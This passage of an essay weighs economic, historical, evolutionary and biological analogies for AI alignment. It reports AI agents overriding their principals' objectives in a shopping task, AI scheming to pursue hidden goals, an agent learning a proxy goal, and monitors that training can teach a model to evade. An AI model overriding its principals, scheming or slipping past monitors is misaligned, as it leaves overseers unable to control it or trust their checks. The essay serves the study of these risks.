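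Christiano worried that AI systems would collect ordinary rents until they had more influence than people. He told Carlier and Davidson that he did not expect unusually large rents. Economic models can help estimate the size of an agent's rents, but not what the agent does with them. A model of employment, for example, includes an employee's wages but not whether the employee later uses them to harm the employer.

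Hanson answered that real principals are often unaware of things, and that if models without unawareness had failed to explain much, economists would have had good reason to add it. He also noted that critics can accuse any theory of making unrealistic assumptions. Carlier and Davidson replied that the economists they consulted expected to learn little from such models, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions, as they do in the example of the faked success. Hanson countered that supply and demand is also a simple theory but is still useful.

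Hanson is right that real delegation is full of surprises. But economists have hardly ever varied how much smarter the agent is than the principal, so their failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none.

History offers better evidence about the child monarch. Edward V of England became king at twelve in 1483, and within three months the uncle governing for him had taken the crown. One case shows little about what usually happens, but historians could compare many child monarchs whose guardians differed in ability. They would also have to consider who else could restrain a guardian. Rival nobles were often as capable as the guardian, and people may have no equally capable allies against an advanced AI.

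Researchers can now study delegation to AI directly. In 2023 Phelps and Ranson reported that agents based on GPT-3.5 and its successor, GPT-4, overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. Two models are too few to show whether greater capability makes this worse. An experimenter could test this by giving the same overseer a series of increasingly capable agents, a comparison that the economic models lack.

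*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists have already defined several forms of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals. The economic theory would provide more than new vocabulary if someone used it to design incentives that reduced scheming in tests.

### Did evolution miss its target?

Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but few people organise their lives around having as many as possible. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that we eat because we like tasty food, not as part of a plan to have more children. For our ancestors, tasty food went along with good nutrition and more offspring. In the same way, an AI could come to want things that merely accompanied its developers' target during training.

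Some critics deny that evolution missed its target. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's own standard, since about eight billion people now carry copies of human genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out that evolution has no goals, so whoever makes the comparison has to imagine one for it, with some of the same freedom that lets an observer find a utility function for any behaviour. Humans are a great success if the target is copies of genes, but if it is a creature that wants descendants above all, evolution missed it, and women in most rich countries now have fewer than two children on average. Alignment researchers have reason to prefer the second standard, because an AI's wants will guide it in situations that its training did not cover.

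Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, makes a more serious objection in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022) and a later essay. Evolution shaped the brain's way of learning and its built-in rewards, such as pleasure in sweet food, but did not correct what each brain went on to learn during its lifetime. AI developers can choose the training data and reward particular outputs. Pope therefore expects to learn more about AI from how a person's rewards shape their values over a lifetime than from evolution. He also argues that ancient and modern people come from separate training runs, because someone born in a city learns there from the start. He therefore rejects the idea that evolution trained people on the savannah and then released them into cities.

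The later essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), addresses the fear that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. People who expect this often cite the rise of human civilisation, which was very fast by evolution's standards. Pope attributes that rise to culture. A brain that updates itself twice a second makes over a billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one. Before culture, nearly all this learning was lost when the learner died. If culture preserves even a ten-thousandth of it, knowledge grows about 100,000 times faster than it would through genes. AI developers don't discard learning on this scale, so he sees no reason to expect a similar leap.

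Pope draws from this the strictest form of the requirement for a shared mechanism: if we understand what caused the human leap, and that cause is absent from AI development, then human evolution is no evidence at all about how fast AI will develop.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that hardly any historical comparison would survive this rule. He argues that if civilisation had taken millions of years to develop and people consciously tried to spread their genes, we would surely find that reassuring about AI. He concludes that what actually happened must be at least some cause for worry.

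Both arguments are valid, but they apply to people with different knowledge. Someone certain that the cause of the human leap is absent from AI development learns nothing more from the leap itself. Someone less certain does learn something. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a researcher would put the chance of a sudden leap in AI at 0.3 without the human case, and at 0.6 if the human leap had a cause that AI shares. If the researcher is 80 per cent sure that there is no shared cause, the answer should be

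0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Jan Kulveit argues in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* that Pope's account of evolutionary history is misleading. Chimpanzees and songbirds also learn from older animals but haven't developed a civilisation, so passing on some knowledge can't be enough to produce one. Pope accepts that AI could still advance very fast if AIs contributed to AI research or gathered their own training data, though he expects a smaller leap. Mowshowitz thinks both processes closely resemble people teaching one another. Since Pope wrote, developers have also trained models to reason at length before answering, so a model now does more work between updates.

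Experiments on AI can replace part of the comparison. Pope suggests choosing an alignment technique and a recent advance in capabilities at random and checking whether the advance makes the technique less effective. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested whether an AI can learn something other than what its training was meant to teach. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. This is better evidence about AI than people's taste for sugar, because it comes from a trained network. The experiment shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how common it will be in advanced AI.

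### Cancer as a conflict between a body and its cells

*"Bottom-up" agent foundations* proposes building a theory of agency starting with viruses and cells. Any cell in the body could multiply at the expense of the rest, but most don't, and the paper describes the body's defences against cancer as a solution to this alignment problem between a whole and its parts. It predicts that some of the theory, though not most of it, will apply to AI.

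This way of thinking leads to a testable prediction in biology. Suppose one person in five gets cancer and every cell carries the same risk. An animal with 50 times as many cells would avoid cancer with probability 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. Elephants should therefore almost always get cancer unless they evolved stronger defences. In 2015 Lisa Abegglen and colleagues reported that elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, compared with one in people. This gene helps damaged cells destroy themselves. Elephant cells also destroyed themselves more readily than human cells after DNA damage.

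The calculation doesn't apply directly to a large group of AI agents. Cells go wrong mostly one at a time, but copies of the same AI model share their faults, so 50 copies may fail together. Copies that monitor one another may also overlook the same problem.

The idea that parts will come to serve the whole depends on other features of bodies. Nearly all of an animal's cells carry the same genes, which they can normally pass on only through its eggs or sperm. People and AIs have no such common interest. Evolution also improved the body's defences against cancer over many generations in which animals died of it, whereas some alignment failures may allow no second attempt.

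The warning from tumours depends less on these differences. The immune system kills the cancer cells it recognises, so those it can't recognise survive and multiply. Developers who keep training a model until a monitor stops finding problems may likewise select for problems the monitor can't detect. They can check for this with a second monitor that wasn't used in training.

In *From Cancer to AI Alignment*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin (2026) connect cancer to externalities, which are costs people bear without having agreed to them. Suppose Alice's parties are worth $10 to her and cost Bob $20 in lost sleep. If both are rational, Bob pays her $15 to stop, and each is $5 better off. If the parties are worth $20 to her and cost him only $10, he puts up with them. Lyons and colleagues argue that because economists assume people are rational, they have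 to say Bob chose the outcome in both cases, so the noise is never an externality.

One approach to this problem uses the cognitive light cone, which is the size in space and time of the largest goal an agent can pursue. It defines an externality as an event that matters to an agent's goals but lies outside its cone. Body cells exchange electrical signals, which let them pursue goals as large as building a limb. A cell that loses this connection returns to the goals of a single-celled organism and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings. Prices connect people in a similar way. If someone's bread goes mouldy and they buy another loaf, the price rises slightly and others buy less without knowing about the mould.

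Lyons and colleagues predict that restoring the electrical signals could restrain tumours, and they cite several experiments in which it did. One of these, by Brook Chernet and Levin in 2013, used frog tadpoles. But a biologist who had never heard of cognitive light cones could expect the same result from knowing that a cell's voltage affects how it divides. The experiments also don't test the step from tumours to AI.

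Cancer offers alignment researchers only a comparison and a few specific warnings until someone uses it to predict successfully how a particular signal changes the behaviour of AI agents. For example, experimenters could give several agents separate tasks that draw on the same budget, and let each agent see how far the others are from finishing. Lyons and colleagues' account suggests that the agents would then hinder one another less. The experimenters should compare them with agents that get no such signal but are told to be considerate.

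### When a partial counterpart helps

The useful conclusions from contracts, delegation, evolution and cancer depend on a few conditions that can be checked in an AI. For example, researchers can measure whether a reward for speed reduces courtesy, or move the coin and see where the agent goes. Other conclusions mislead because they depend on something so familiar in the original setting that people forget to list it, such as a court or a fixed set of possible actions.

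Partial counterparts are therefore usually more useful for warning than for reassurance. A researcher can show that a certain failure is possible by finding one cause that could also operate in AI, but showing that delegation to AI will be safe requires finding every safeguard that makes human delegation tolerable and checking that AI has it or something as good. Warnings can also mislead, and the human leap in abilities would be a misleading one if Pope is right about its cause.

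A researcher who lists the differences alone will probably miss some of these safeguards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that economists needed legal scholars and other social scientists to remind them how much a contract depends on the society around it. An alignment researcher who borrows a model from economics or biology could ask people who work with real contracts or tumours what the model leaves out.
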